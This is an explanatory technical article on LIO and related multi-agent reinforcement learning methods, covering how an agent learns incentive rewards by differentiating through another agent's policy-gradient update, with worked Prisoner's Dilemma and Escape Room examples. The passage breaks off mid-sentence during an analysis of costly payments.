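# Learning Incentive Functions by Differentiating Through a Co-Player's Learning Update

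## Why is it hard for a learning agent to learn whom to reward, and for what?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. When several such agents share an environment and each has its own reward, they often settle into behaviour that is bad for all of them. People in that position use wages, subsidies and bribes. A small family of algorithms similarly lets learning agents reward one another. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main one, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), for agents that pursue their own reward.

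In these algorithms, one agent, the incentivizer, learns an incentive function, which maps its observations and the other agents' actions to the rewards it gives them. An agent that receives these rewards, the recipient, trains on them together with its extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. The incentivizer works out how a reward will alter the recipient's next learning step, and adjusts the reward so that the incentivizer does better after that step. This is more roundabout than treating reward-giving as one more action and learning it with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the simpler method has a timing problem.

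### How an agent learns from reward

The usual model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. At each time step t the game is in some state s, every agent picks an action a, and the state and the actions together settle everyone's reward and the odds of each possible next state. Agent i receives

rⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ)

so its earnings depend on what the other agents do, but it has no stake in theirs.

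A policy is an agent's rule for acting, written as a probability for each action in each state:

π(a | s; θ)

The parameters θ are the adjustable numbers behind the rule, often the weights of a neural network. To learn is to change θ.

What the agent tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards from time t to the end of the episode (one play of the game from start to finish):

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

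The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After an episode, a policy gradient method makes this update:

θ̂ = θ + β Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to make the action aₜ more likely. A high return after the action pushes θ far in that direction, and a negative return pushes it the other way. The learning rate β scales the step. The update uses only what followed the action within the episode, so it doesn't account for why the action paid off.

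When several agents learn at once, the consequences of an action also change over time, because the other agents keep updating their parameters. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this non-stationarity among the field's basic difficulties. It uses the term "naive learner" for an agent that ignores the non-stationarity and treats the others as part of a fixed environment. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) says such an agent treats another learner as no different in kind from a tree.

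### Two games

The first running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The row player's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Each player gets −2, but would get −1 if both cooperated.

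That makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when all act that way. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) separates two motives for defecting, greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector). In the table each is 1, so any reward above 1 for cooperating would remove both.

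Players can also sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) if they meet repeatedly and remember the last round. Naive learners mostly fail to learn this strategy. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for mutual defection.

The second example is Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues designed to make incentives necessary. In ER(N, M), N agents move between a start position, a lever and a door. An agent at the door earns +10 and ends the game, but the door opens only if M other agents pull the lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, or for making any other move while fewer than M agents are there. Staying put carries no penalty, and the episode ends after five steps if nobody has got out.

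The best possible total in ER(2,1) is 9, which is 10 for the agent that leaves minus 1 for the one at the lever. In ER(3,2) it is 8. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can gain by cooperating, Escape Room requires somebody to take a loss, and the environment never compensates them for it. An agent that expects to earn 10 could easily give the agent at the lever a little more than 1, if it could learn to.

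### The delay

In a single-move version of ER(2,1), agent 2 either pulls the lever or stays put. Agent 1 watches and goes through the door if it is open. Agent 1 also has an extra action that gives agent 2 a reward of 2 and lowers its own reward by 2. In this example, agent 2 currently pulls the lever with probability 0.2.

When agent 2 pulls, agent 1 ends the episode with a return of 10 if it does not pay and 8 if it does. Agent 1's policy gradient update uses these returns, so on average the update makes agent 1 less likely to pay.

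The payment turns agent 2's loss of 1 from pulling the lever into a gain of 1. Suppose agent 2 pulls with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), initially 0.2, and has a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for real use but simplifies the arithmetic. The expected policy gradient step is p(1 − p) times what pulling earns, so θ falls by 0.16 without payment and rises by 0.16 with it. The probability of pulling becomes about 0.176 without payment and 0.227 with it. Since an open door is worth 10 to agent 1, its expected earnings in the next episode, before any new payments, are 1.76 or 2.27. Paying 2 whenever agent 2 pulls the lever therefore reduces agent 1's earnings by 0.40 on average in the current episode and raises them by 0.51 in the next.

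Agent 1's learning rule cannot connect the incentive it gave to the extra 0.51 that follows. The 0.51 arrives in the next episode, so the update credits it to whatever agent 1 does then, which may well be giving no incentive. The reward agent 1 gave up is still counted in the episode where it gave the incentive.

The gap is wider at realistic learning rates. Yang and colleagues trained their LIO agents' policies in Escape Room with a learning rate of 0.0001. At that rate, an agent that rewards another still gives up 0.40 but gains only about 0.00005 in the following episode, so giving the reward is worthwhile only if very many small shifts add up. They offer this argument as a hypothesis about agents with a "give-reward" action, and such agents did succeed only erratically in their experiments.

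Baumann and colleagues had made the same point two years earlier in terms of derivatives. The total reward V(θ¹, θ²) that two players can expect from the game does not depend directly on η, the parameters of a rule that pays them, so the derivative of V with respect to η is zero. An excellent payment rule and a useless one give the same V until the players have learned from them. If payments also have a cost, the only remaining gradient is toward paying less.

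Ordinary reinforcement learning could still work in principle if the giver kept its incentive function fixed over a long block of the recipient's episodes and scored it at the end. Yang and colleagues built such an agent for comparison, but had to pair it with a simple, fast-learning recipient to keep the blocks from becoming impractically long. The argument also assumes that the recipient does not react within the episode. If the recipient's policy took the rewards it had just received as an input, it could respond immediately, and the giver's return would reflect the effect. But if the recipient responds only by learning, the giver needs an objective that includes that learning.

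### Choosing with the response in view

Optimisation theory has a name for a choice whose value depends on how somebody else will respond. In a bilevel problem, a leader picks x and a follower answers with the y that is best for the follower:

choose x to maximise F(x, y(x)), where y(x) is the y that maximises f(x, y)

*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the example of a government that wants less fertiliser in the rivers. The government does not control the farmers, but it can offer to pay them for keeping their fertiliser use within a set range. To choose the payment well, it has to work out how farmers would respond to each amount.

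The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 changed a standard model of two competing firms by letting one anticipate the other. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) works through the model. Suppose, for example, that the margin on each unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If each firm takes the other's output as given, both make 4 units and earn 16. If the first firm knows how the second will respond, it makes 6 units, the second firm's best response is to make 3, and their profits are 18 and 9. The second firm still chooses its best response to the first firm's output, but the first firm now earns more because it considers how the second would respond to each output it could choose.

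An incentivizer is a leader in this sense, with η in the place of x and the recipient's policy parameters θ in the place of y. Yang and colleagues describe LIO as an iterative method for a bilevel problem. It departs from the textbook form in one large respect, which is that the follower does not find its best answer. It takes one learning step towards it:

θ̂(η) = θ + β × (policy gradient on extrinsic reward plus payments)

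Replacing the follower's best response with a single gradient step has practical advantages. Exact bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly, while a single gradient step takes little computation to calculate and differentiate. A follower may also have several equally good responses. In Escape Room, for example, a payment of exactly 1 leaves an agent indifferent between the lever and staying put. The theory then needs an extra assumption about whether the follower will favour the leader, but a gradient step avoids this because it has only one result. The drawback is that the incentivizer optimises against the recipient's behaviour after one update, which may differ from the behaviour it eventually learns.

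The leader in the textbook problem usually has complete knowledge of the follower, as Pujara and Sinha note, and this feature also carries over in full. Salas points out that one can read the whole problem as the leader's alone, with the lower level as the leader's model of the follower. On that reading, the quality of the model limits how good an incentive can be.

### Where the idea came from

The technique of differentiating through a learning step came from work on agents that learn alone. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, started from an observation that Satinder Singh and others had developed around 2010: for an agent with limited data and computing power, the best reward to learn from need not be the reward that defines the task. Earlier methods had found such rewards by exhaustive search, or only for agents that plan ahead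 with a fixed procedure. Zheng and colleagues let the agent update its policy on the task reward plus an extra, learned one with parameters η, and then improved η with the chain rule:

∇_η J = ∇_θ̂ J · ∇_η θ̂

J is the return from task reward alone. The first factor measures how that return changes with the updated policy, and the second measures how the updated policy changes with the learned reward. Their product is a meta-gradient, the derivative of a later return with respect to something that shaped an earlier learning step. Adding the learned reward improved results on most, but not all, of the video games and simulated robots tested.

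A month later, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same derivative to settings that engineers normally fix by hand, including the discount factor. Their agent set what was then a record on 57 Atari games. Their procedure updates the policy on one sample of experience and measures the result on the next. They credit this principle to Richard Sutton's 1992 work, and LIO later adopted it.

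In both cases the agent differentiates through its own update, about which it knows everything. Foerster and colleagues had already turned the derivative on somebody else's. In their algorithm LOLA, agent 1 does not maximise its return against agent 2's present policy. It maximises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the step that agent 2 would take next as a naive learner. Choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how others learn has since gone by the name of opponent shaping. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, close to full cooperation, and mostly arrived at tit-for-tat. But a LOLA agent can influence the other only through its own moves in the game, so the moves have to serve two purposes at once. It also shapes the other for its own advantage, which, as Baumann and colleagues remark, does not always promote cooperation.

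Baumann and colleagues influenced the players through payments instead of through moves in the game. A planning agent outside the game observes what the players do and gives rewards or punishments of up to 3. It adjusts its parameters to raise the players' total reward after their next learning step, V(θ¹ + Δθ¹, θ² + Δθ²). That total does depend on η, because the payments enter each Δθ. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same greed and fear as the table above, two players who each initially cooperated a quarter of the time reached mutual cooperation with probability 98.7% after 4,000 episodes, compared with 0.004% without the planner. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once it had become rare, because punishment then cost less.

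But when they switched the planner off and let the players keep learning, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell back to 0.48%. It survived in Stag Hunt, where no player gains by leaving mutual cooperation once it is established. The 98.7% came from exact derivatives; with derivatives estimated from sampled play, as any larger game would require, the figure was 61.3% and varied widely between runs. They also proposed inferring the players' hidden parameters from their actions, but left testing this to later work.

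The planner's goal was to maximize the players' total reward, and it had no reward of its own at stake. All its games were single-move, although one had ten players. In LIO, the players themselves give the rewards, each trying to maximize its own return, and the games last many steps.

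## How does an agent differentiate through another agent's learning step?

An LIO agent separately learns a policy, with parameters θ, and an incentive function, with parameters η. The incentive function is a neural network that outputs a reward for each of the other agents, but not for the agent itself. Rewards cannot go below 0, so an LIO agent cannot penalize others. Yang and colleagues also capped each reward, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room, with the cap high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating.

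Unlike a policy that samples its actions, the incentive function is deterministic. The same observation and actions always produce the same rewards, so the agent can calculate exactly how a small change in η would have changed the rewards it gave. It still has to work out how those rewards would have changed the recipient's policy, and how that would have affected its own return.

### One round of training

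Every agent in LIO can both give and receive rewards, but to keep the formulas short, we consider one incentivizer, i, and one recipient, j. The reward that i gives j at time step t is uₜ(η).

A round begins with an episode that all the agents play with their current policies and incentive functions. At each step the recipient's total reward is its extrinsic reward plus the incentive:

rₜʲ + uₜ(η)

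If several agents reward it, their incentives all add to this sum. After the episode, the recipient updates its policy:

θ̂ = θ + β f, where f = Σₜ Gₜʲ(η) ∇ log π(aₜʲ | oₜʲ; θ)

This is the usual policy gradient step. Here o is the recipient's observation, which may include only part of the state. The return Gₜʲ(η) now includes the incentives, so the return and θ̂ both depend on η.

The agents then play a second episode with their updated policies. This is the validation trajectory, on which the incentivizer measures what its rewards achieved. Its objective is

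J(η) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r̂ₜⁱ] − c Σₜ γᵗ |uₜ(η)|

Here r̂ₜⁱ is the incentivizer's extrinsic reward in the second episode, and E is the average over the episodes that the updated policies could produce. With several recipients, the cost adds up the rewards to all of them. The incentivizer moves η a small step in the direction that raises J,

η̂ = η + b ∇_η J(η)

and the next round starts from θ̂ and η̂.

J excludes the rewards that the incentivizer receives from other agents. They count in the update of its own policy, as its other rewards do. The incentive function therefore learns to change what other agents do in the game, not to make them give the incentivizer more rewards.

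The cost term of J comes from the first episode, in which the agent gave its rewards, and the benefit term comes from the second. The cost is a sum of the amounts given, so it has the same units as extrinsic reward. With c = 1, the incentivizer loses 1 when it gives a reward of 1, and a smaller c makes its loss less than the recipient's gain.

Yang and colleagues count this cost when training the incentive function but leave it out of the return that trains the incentivizer's policy, because the policy does not decide what to give. In Escape Room, for example, agent 1 might reward agent 2 for standing at the lever. If the cost of that reward were subtracted from the return that trains agent 1's policy, the policy would undervalue the actions agent 1 took before giving it. Over many episodes, the policy could learn to avoid the situations in which its incentive function gives rewards, which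 are the ones where agent 2 is being helpful. If an agent instead has an ordinary "give-reward" action, the cost should count in its policy's return, because the policy does choose to give the reward.

### The two factors

The cost term is easy to differentiate, since the agent knows its own network. The gradient of the benefit comes from the same chain rule as in the single-agent work, with one term for each recipient:

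∇_η J = Σⱼ (∇_η θ̂ʲ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ʲ J

The first factor is a table of how much every policy parameter would have moved if each incentive parameter had been slightly different. Differentiating the update gives

∇_η θ̂ = β Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜʲ | oₜʲ; θ) (∇_η Gₜʲ)ᵀ

The old parameters θ drop out because the recipient had them before the round began. Its extrinsic rewards also drop out of ∇_η G because the environment sets them independently of η, leaving only the incentives.

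The second factor measures how the incentivizer's return would change if the recipient's new policy were slightly different:

∇_θ̂ J = E[Σₜ Ĝₜⁱ ∇ log π(âₜʲ | ôₜʲ; θ̂)]

The gradient of the incentivizer's return with respect to the recipient's policy parameters has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the recipient's actions with another agent's return. A recipient that followed this gradient would be learning to increase the incentivizer's return. Instead, the recipient learns to increase its own total reward, which the incentivizer can change only by giving it rewards.

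Multiplying the factors shows what LIO does to each reward. If v stands for the second factor, the product is

∇_η J = β Σₜ [v · ∇ log π(aₜʲ | oₜʲ; θ)] ∇_η Gₜʲ

The bracket is a single number for each action the recipient took. It is positive when making that action more likely would change the recipient's policy in a way that benefits the incentivizer. The incentivizer raises the rewards that followed the action if the number is positive and lowers them if it is negative.

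This calculation needs ∇ log π for the recipient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which uses the same chain rule to learn rewards for a single agent, notes that this restricts the method to agents that learn by policy gradient. The underlying idea applies more broadly. Xu and colleagues point out that most deep reinforcement learning updates are differentiable functions of the return, including those of agents that learn action values instead of a policy. But each kind of learner needs its own formula for the first factor, and the incentivizer has to know which one applies. The basic form of LIO also uses the recipient's θ directly, though LIO can use an estimate instead.

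### A lever and one number

Suppose a recipient loses 1 unit of reward each time it pulls a lever, which it does with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The parameter θ starts at 0, so the recipient initially pulls the lever half the time, and its learning rate β is 0.1. Each time the recipient pulls the lever, the giver receives a reward of 10 and gives the recipient a reward of η. The incentive η is a single number that starts at 0, and c is 0.

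Pulling earns the recipient η − 1. The slope of σ at 0 is 0.25, so its expected policy update is

θ̂ = 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 × (η − 1) = 0.025(η − 1)

The first factor, dθ̂/dη, is therefore 0.025. With η = 0 the recipient moves to θ̂ = −0.025, a little further from the lever. The giver's expected return after the update is 10σ(θ̂), and its slope there is about 2.5, which is the second factor. The gradient is

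0.025 × 2.5 ≈ 0.0625

The gradient is positive, so the giver raises its payment. With a learning rate b of 1, η becomes 0.0625.

A payment of 0.0625 is far too small to make pulling worthwhile, but the giver still gains from it because the recipient drifts away from the lever slightly more slowly. If the calculation is repeated, η grows by about 0.06 per round and passes 1 in the seventeenth round. By then the probability of pulling has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.447, and it climbs from there. Every small increase in the payment measurably changes the recipient's update, so the giver doesn't have to find a large enough payment by chance. If payments had a cost c, the first gradient would be smaller by 0.5c, since the recipient pulls half the time, and any c above 0.125 would make it negative.

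These figures are averages, but a real LIO agent sees only sampled episodes. The first factor is 0.05 if the recipient pulls the lever in the first episode and zero if it doesn't, because it then receives no payment. The second factor is about 5.1 if the recipient pulls again in the validation trajectory and zero otherwise. So roughly one round in four yields an estimate of 0.26, and the rest yield zero. If the recipient pulled the lever only one time in a hundred, about one round in ten thousand would be informative. Yang and colleagues therefore make every agent choose a random action some of the time, with a probability that declines during training, so that the incentivizer has a chance to observe the effects of its rewards.

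### Keeping the update in the computation graph

In practice nobody writes out the chain rule by hand. Machine-learning software records how the program calculated each number from earlier ones, in a structure called a computation graph, and works backward through it to find derivatives. Yang and colleagues give the software a single quantity to minimise:

Loss = −Σₜ Ĝₜⁱ log π(âₜʲ | ôₜʲ; θ̂)

with one such sum for each recipient. This looks like the usual loss for training the recipient's policy, but here the program differentiates it with respect to η. The software can do that only if θ̂ is still in the graph as a formula that contains η. In the lever example, a program that has stored θ̂ as the number −0.025 will find that 10σ(−0.025) does not depend on η, and will report a gradient of zero. A program that has kept θ̂ as 0.025(η − 1) will find 0.0625.

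This mistake is easy to make because standard training code overwrites the old parameters with plain numbers after each update. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by computing the first factor from a replica of the recipient's update step. If an LIO program lost the connection, only the cost term would have a gradient, and the agent would learn to give nothing.

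*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compared LOLA with a variant called LookAhead. Both predict the other agent's next learning step, but LOLA differentiates through that step, while LookAhead treats it as fixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. To cooperate, the agents had to differentiate through the predicted step as well as predict it.

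The recipient's θ at the start of a round depends partly on the rewards it received in earlier rounds, but LIO deliberately leaves this dependence out of the gradient. Xu and colleagues had described the same choice for single agents. Their general method keeps a running record of how earlier settings shaped the current parameters, with a factor that makes older effects fade. Setting that factor to zero leaves only the effect on the latest update, which they call greedy but often sufficient. An incentivizer could instead differentiate through several recipient updates in a row, but this would take a longer calculation.

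### How this differs from LOLA

A LOLA agent uses one set of parameters, θ¹, both to play the game and to influence the other player, while a LIO agent uses separate parameters, η, to influence the other player. In Escape Room, a LIO agent can therefore learn to walk through the door and to reward whoever opens it without compromising between the two. Unlike LOLA, LIO requires an environment where agents can give each other rewards.

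The two gradients also contain different terms. Foerster and colleagues approximated the first agent's return after the second agent's step Δθ² as

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to the two agents' parameters. Differentiating this with respect to θ¹ gives three terms:

∇₁V¹ + (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹ + (∇₁∇₂V¹) Δθ²

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The term with ∇₁Δθ² accounts for how agent 1 can alter what agent 2 learns. The last term, a mixed derivative, accounts for how the effect of agent 2's step on agent 1's return depends on agent 1's policy. Foerster and colleagues dropped this last term to isolate the shaping of the other agent, and left the study of its effect to future work.

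Yang and colleagues criticize LOLA for omitting the mixed derivative, which is generally not zero. In LIO the corresponding term is zero, because the incentivizer's extrinsic return does not depend directly on η. This is not quite exact in their Escape Room experiments, where LIO agents also observe how much they have given so far in the episode and could change their own moves in response. The criticism applies only to the original LOLA. Letcher and colleagues kept the mixed derivative in their own algorithm, and LOLA-DiCE, a 2018 successor to LOLA, keeps it too. An exact form of LOLA also differentiates V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) directly, without approximation.

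Restoring the term does not fix LOLA's best-known weakness either. Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which two riders face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. Both do best when they coordinate their pedalling, but each finds it easier to pedal forward. Each LOLA rider pedals forward, assuming the other will learn to give way. Since both do so, they end up worse off than at any of the game's stable solutions. This happens because the shaping term itself can push the riders away from a solution they have already reached.

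One suspected cause was that a LOLA agent models the other as a naive learner, which is false when the other is also a LOLA agent. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) developed a method in which each agent correctly models the other's update. They proved that this did not solve the problem, although the agents did learn stably over a wider range of learning rates. Two LIO agents model each other slightly more accurately than two LOLA agents do, because each one's policy does learn by ordinary policy gradient, as the other assumes. However, neither accounts for changes in the other's incentive function.

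LOLA and LIO also differ in timing. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next learning step and optimises against it before the other agent takes it. Letcher and colleagues point out that the calculation also assumes that this step responds to the LOLA agent's new parameters, which the other agent cannot see until later. An LIO agent waits for the recipient to update on the rewards it received, then observes a new episode. Yang and colleagues argue that this measures the effect of the incentives more accurately and with less variance. The measurement still lags by one round, because the incentivizer corrects η for an update that the recipient has already made, then applies the new η to the next one.

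### The one-episode version

The drawback of waiting is that each round takes two episodes. Zheng and colleagues had faced the same problem when they learned extra rewards for single agents, and they reused the first episode. Because the updated policy might have chosen different actions, they used importance sampling, which weights each action by how likely it is under the new policy compared with the old one.

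Yang and colleagues tested the shortcut in an asymmetric version of Escape Room with fixed roles. Agent 1 was the incentivizer, and agent 2 was an ordinary policy gradient learner. Agent 1 can only wait or go to the door. It loses 1 at every step in which agent 2 does not pull the lever, and earns 10 if it reaches the door while agent 2 is pulling. Agent 2 loses 1 whenever it moves, and can earn only through payments from agent 1.

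With two episodes per round, the agents' combined return quickly approached the maximum of 9. Agent 2's average return stayed slightly below zero because early payments had made it very likely to pull, and as its random exploration declined, it kept pulling even when the payments no longer covered its cost. In the one-episode version, agent 1's return was much lower and varied more, and agent 1 paid more than was needed to get agent 2 to move.

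The lever example suggests one reason for overpaying. If the agent evaluates its payments on the same episode that determined them, the two factors are no longer independent. When the recipient does not pull, both are zero. When it pulls, which happens half the time, the first is 0.05 and the second, after the importance-sampling correction, is about 5. The average of the product is 0.125, twice the true gradient. For a recipient that pulls one time in five, the estimate would be about five times too large. Evaluating the payments on a fresh episode removes this dependence.

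Yang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, though, and they trained the incentive function with an optimiser that rescales gradients, which would hide a constant exaggeration. Their comparison covers only one small game. It supports using a second episode, but it does not directly test LIO's timing against LOLA's, because the one-episode version also had access to the recipient's updated parameters. The 2022 algorithm by Yang, Wang and colleagues avoids collecting an extra episode every round by using each validation trajectory as the next round's learning episode.

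### Second derivatives and larger groups

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether LIO could avoid second-order gradients, perhaps by using a value function that took the rewards as inputs. Second-order gradients are derivatives of derivatives, and they are often noisy and computationally intensive. For a policy with a million parameters, the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Yang and colleagues replied that LIO technically has no second-order gradient, because it differentiates with respect to two separate sets of parameters, θ and η.

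The reply is correct about the Hessian. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) derived the gradient for any number of recipient updates. Hessians of the recipient's objective enter only from the second update onward, because each later step starts from parameters that the earlier ones have changed. With one update, the gradient contains no such Hessian but still requires two differentiations, first with respect to θ to compute the recipient's step and then with respect to η to differentiate that step.

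By that standard, LOLA's correction for two agents has no Hessian of a single parameter set either. LIO's practical advantage is that it has less to estimate. A LOLA agent that learns from sampled play estimates its mixed derivative by multiplying the ∇ log π terms of two agents, both of which depend on randomly chosen actions. The sampled version of Baumann and colleagues' planner does the same. In LIO the incentive function is not random, so the first factor contains only the recipient's ∇ log π, and the incentivizer calculates the rest exactly. The incentivizer also doesn't need to store the table of derivatives, because the product with v reduces to one weight per time step.

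Sampling the recipient's update introduces a smaller error. Liu and colleagues show that the average gradient over sampled updates generally differs from the gradient at the average update. In the lever example, the two are 0.06246 and 0.06249, so the error hardly matters. Liu and colleagues' upper bound on this error for a single update grows with the recipient's learning rate and the noise in its policy gradient, and shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled episodes.

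The same reviewer worried that the method would become inefficient in larger groups, since the largest experiment at the time had three agents, and suggested trying five, seven or ten. The authors answered that an incentivizer's computation grows linearly with the number of recipients, because the gradient is a sum with one term for each. They added an Escape Room experiment with five agents, three of whom had to pull the lever, and LIO reached the best possible total of 17 (two agents earning 10 each, minus 3).

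The work grows linearly for a single incentivizer, but if all N agents give rewards, there are N(N − 1) pairs of giver and recipient, or 20 for five agents and 90 for ten. Each term also becomes harder to estimate in larger groups, because the incentivizer's return depends on everyone's actions and the effect of any one recipient's update is harder to isolate.

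## Why do two such agents come to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what if payments cost something?

In Proposition 1, their only theorem about LIO, Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly converge to mutual cooperation. The proof is short because they chose a version of the game they could solve exactly. The agents play forever, with discount factor γ, but remember nothing from one play to the next, so an agent's policy is a single number θ, its probability of cooperating. Its incentive function consists of two payments to the other agent, η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting.

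### The proof

With the payoffs given earlier, a recipient whose partner cooperates with probability q can expect, per play,

cooperating: −q − 3(1 − q) + η_C

defecting: −2(1 − q) + η_D

Cooperating is better by η_C − η_D − 1. The probability q drops out because defecting gains exactly 1 against either move. Discounting over endless play multiplies the difference by 1/(1 − γ), so the recipient's policy update is

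θ̂ = θ + (η_C − η_D − 1) β/(1 − γ)

The recipient becomes more cooperative only if the gap between the two payments exceeds 1.

For the incentivizer, the recipient's cooperation is worth 2 per play. It gets −1 instead of −3 if it cooperates itself, and 0 instead of −2 if it defects. Its return therefore rises by 2/(1 − γ) for each unit of θ̂. From the update above, θ̂ rises by β/(1 − γ) for each unit of η_C and falls by as much for each unit of η_D. Multiplying the two factors and the incentivizer's learning rate b gives

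η_C rises by 2bβ/(1 − γ)², and η_D falls by 2bβ/(1 − γ)²

in every training round. Neither change depends on θ or on the current payments, so the gap grows at a constant rate and eventually passes 1. From then on the recipient cooperates more after every update. The same algebra with the agents swapped covers the other direction. Once both gaps exceed 1, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium of the game with payments.

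Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the recipient initially cooperates half the time, and both payments start at 1.5, the middle of the allowed range. Then η_C rises and η_D falls by 0.2 per training round, and θ changes by a tenth of the amount by which the gap exceeds 1.

| Training round | η_C | η_D | Gap | Change in θ | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
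| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.02 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.06 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | +0.14 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | +0.18 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | +0.20 | 1.00 |

Cooperation falls to 0.32 before it recovers, because the recipient keeps learning to defect while the incentivizer is still learning what to pay. The payment also keeps rising long after it is large enough. A gap just above 1 would be enough, but nothing in the calculation makes the incentivizer stop there.

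### What the proof assumes

Yang and colleagues assume exact gradients, a game without memory, and payments that cost the giver nothing. Without memory, the agents cannot learn tit-for-tat, so the payments alone make them cooperate. If the payments stopped, the update would again push θ down.

The argument holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma, provided the payments can grow large enough. The incentivizer always benefits from the other player's cooperation, so it keeps widening the gap, which only has to exceed the larger of greed and fear. If every payoff in the table were ten times bigger, the threshold would be 10, which an agent with a cap of 3 could never reach. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO's cooperation deteriorates when the payoffs are rescaled.

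The analysis also assumes, less visibly, that θ is the probability itself. A learning agent usually adjusts a parameter from which its policy computes the probability, as the recipient in the lever example did with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With such a policy, the change in p and the growth of the gap are both multiplied by [p(1 − p)]², which is 1/16 when p is 0.5 and about 1/10,000 when p is 0.01. The assumption therefore matters when cooperation is rare, though Yang and colleagues do not discuss it.

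With the numbers above and small steps, the recipient loses about 0.125 of its cooperation probability by the time the gap reaches 1. A recipient that starts at 0.5 can absorb this loss, but one that starts at 0.1 drifts towards never cooperating, learning on both sides slows almost to nothing, and the gap stalls at about 0.55. So even with exact gradients and free payments, two LIO agents with ordinary policies could fail to cooperate if they started out nearly always defecting. A larger b would help, because the incentivizer would then widen the gap faster than the recipient gave up cooperating.

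### Adding a price

Yang and colleagues do not prove or test what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when giving costs something. The calculations that follow extend their proof but are not their results.

LIO's objective subtracts c times the payments made in the first episode. The incentivizer pays η_C with probability θ and η_D with probability 1 − θ, so the expected charge is

c [θ η_C + (1 − θ) η_D] / (1 − γ)

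Raising η_C by one unit adds cθ/(1 − γ) to the charge and 2β/(1 − γ)² to the benefit. The incentivizer therefore raises η_C only while

2β/(1 − γ) > cθ

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.2. At full price (c = 1), the incentivizer raises its payment for cooperation only while the recipient cooperates less than 20% of the time. At θ = 0.5, the benefit of another unit is 2 and the charge is 5, so η_C falls by 0.3 in the first training round instead of rising by 0.2. The payment for defection always falls, since both the charge and the benefit push it down.

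If both payments again start at 1.5, the payment for defection drops to zero after two training rounds. The payment for cooperation falls to 0.43 by the eighth round, and cooperation reaches zero by the twelfth. The payment for cooperation then rises again, because offering it costs nothing while the recipient never cooperates. It passes 1 in the thirteenth round, and cooperation climbs to a little over one half. By then the payments have become expensive, so the incentivizer cuts them and the recipient goes back to defecting. The cycle repeats about every 22 training rounds.

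No value of c makes the agents settle at full cooperation for a payment just above 1, which is what a person bargaining over this game would look for. When c is below 0.2, the benefit outweighs the charge even if the recipient always cooperates, so the payment climbs to its cap of 3. When c is above 0.2, full cooperation cannot last, because the incentivizer cuts its payment whenever the recipient reaches it.

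With the more realistic policy p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the condition is stricter:

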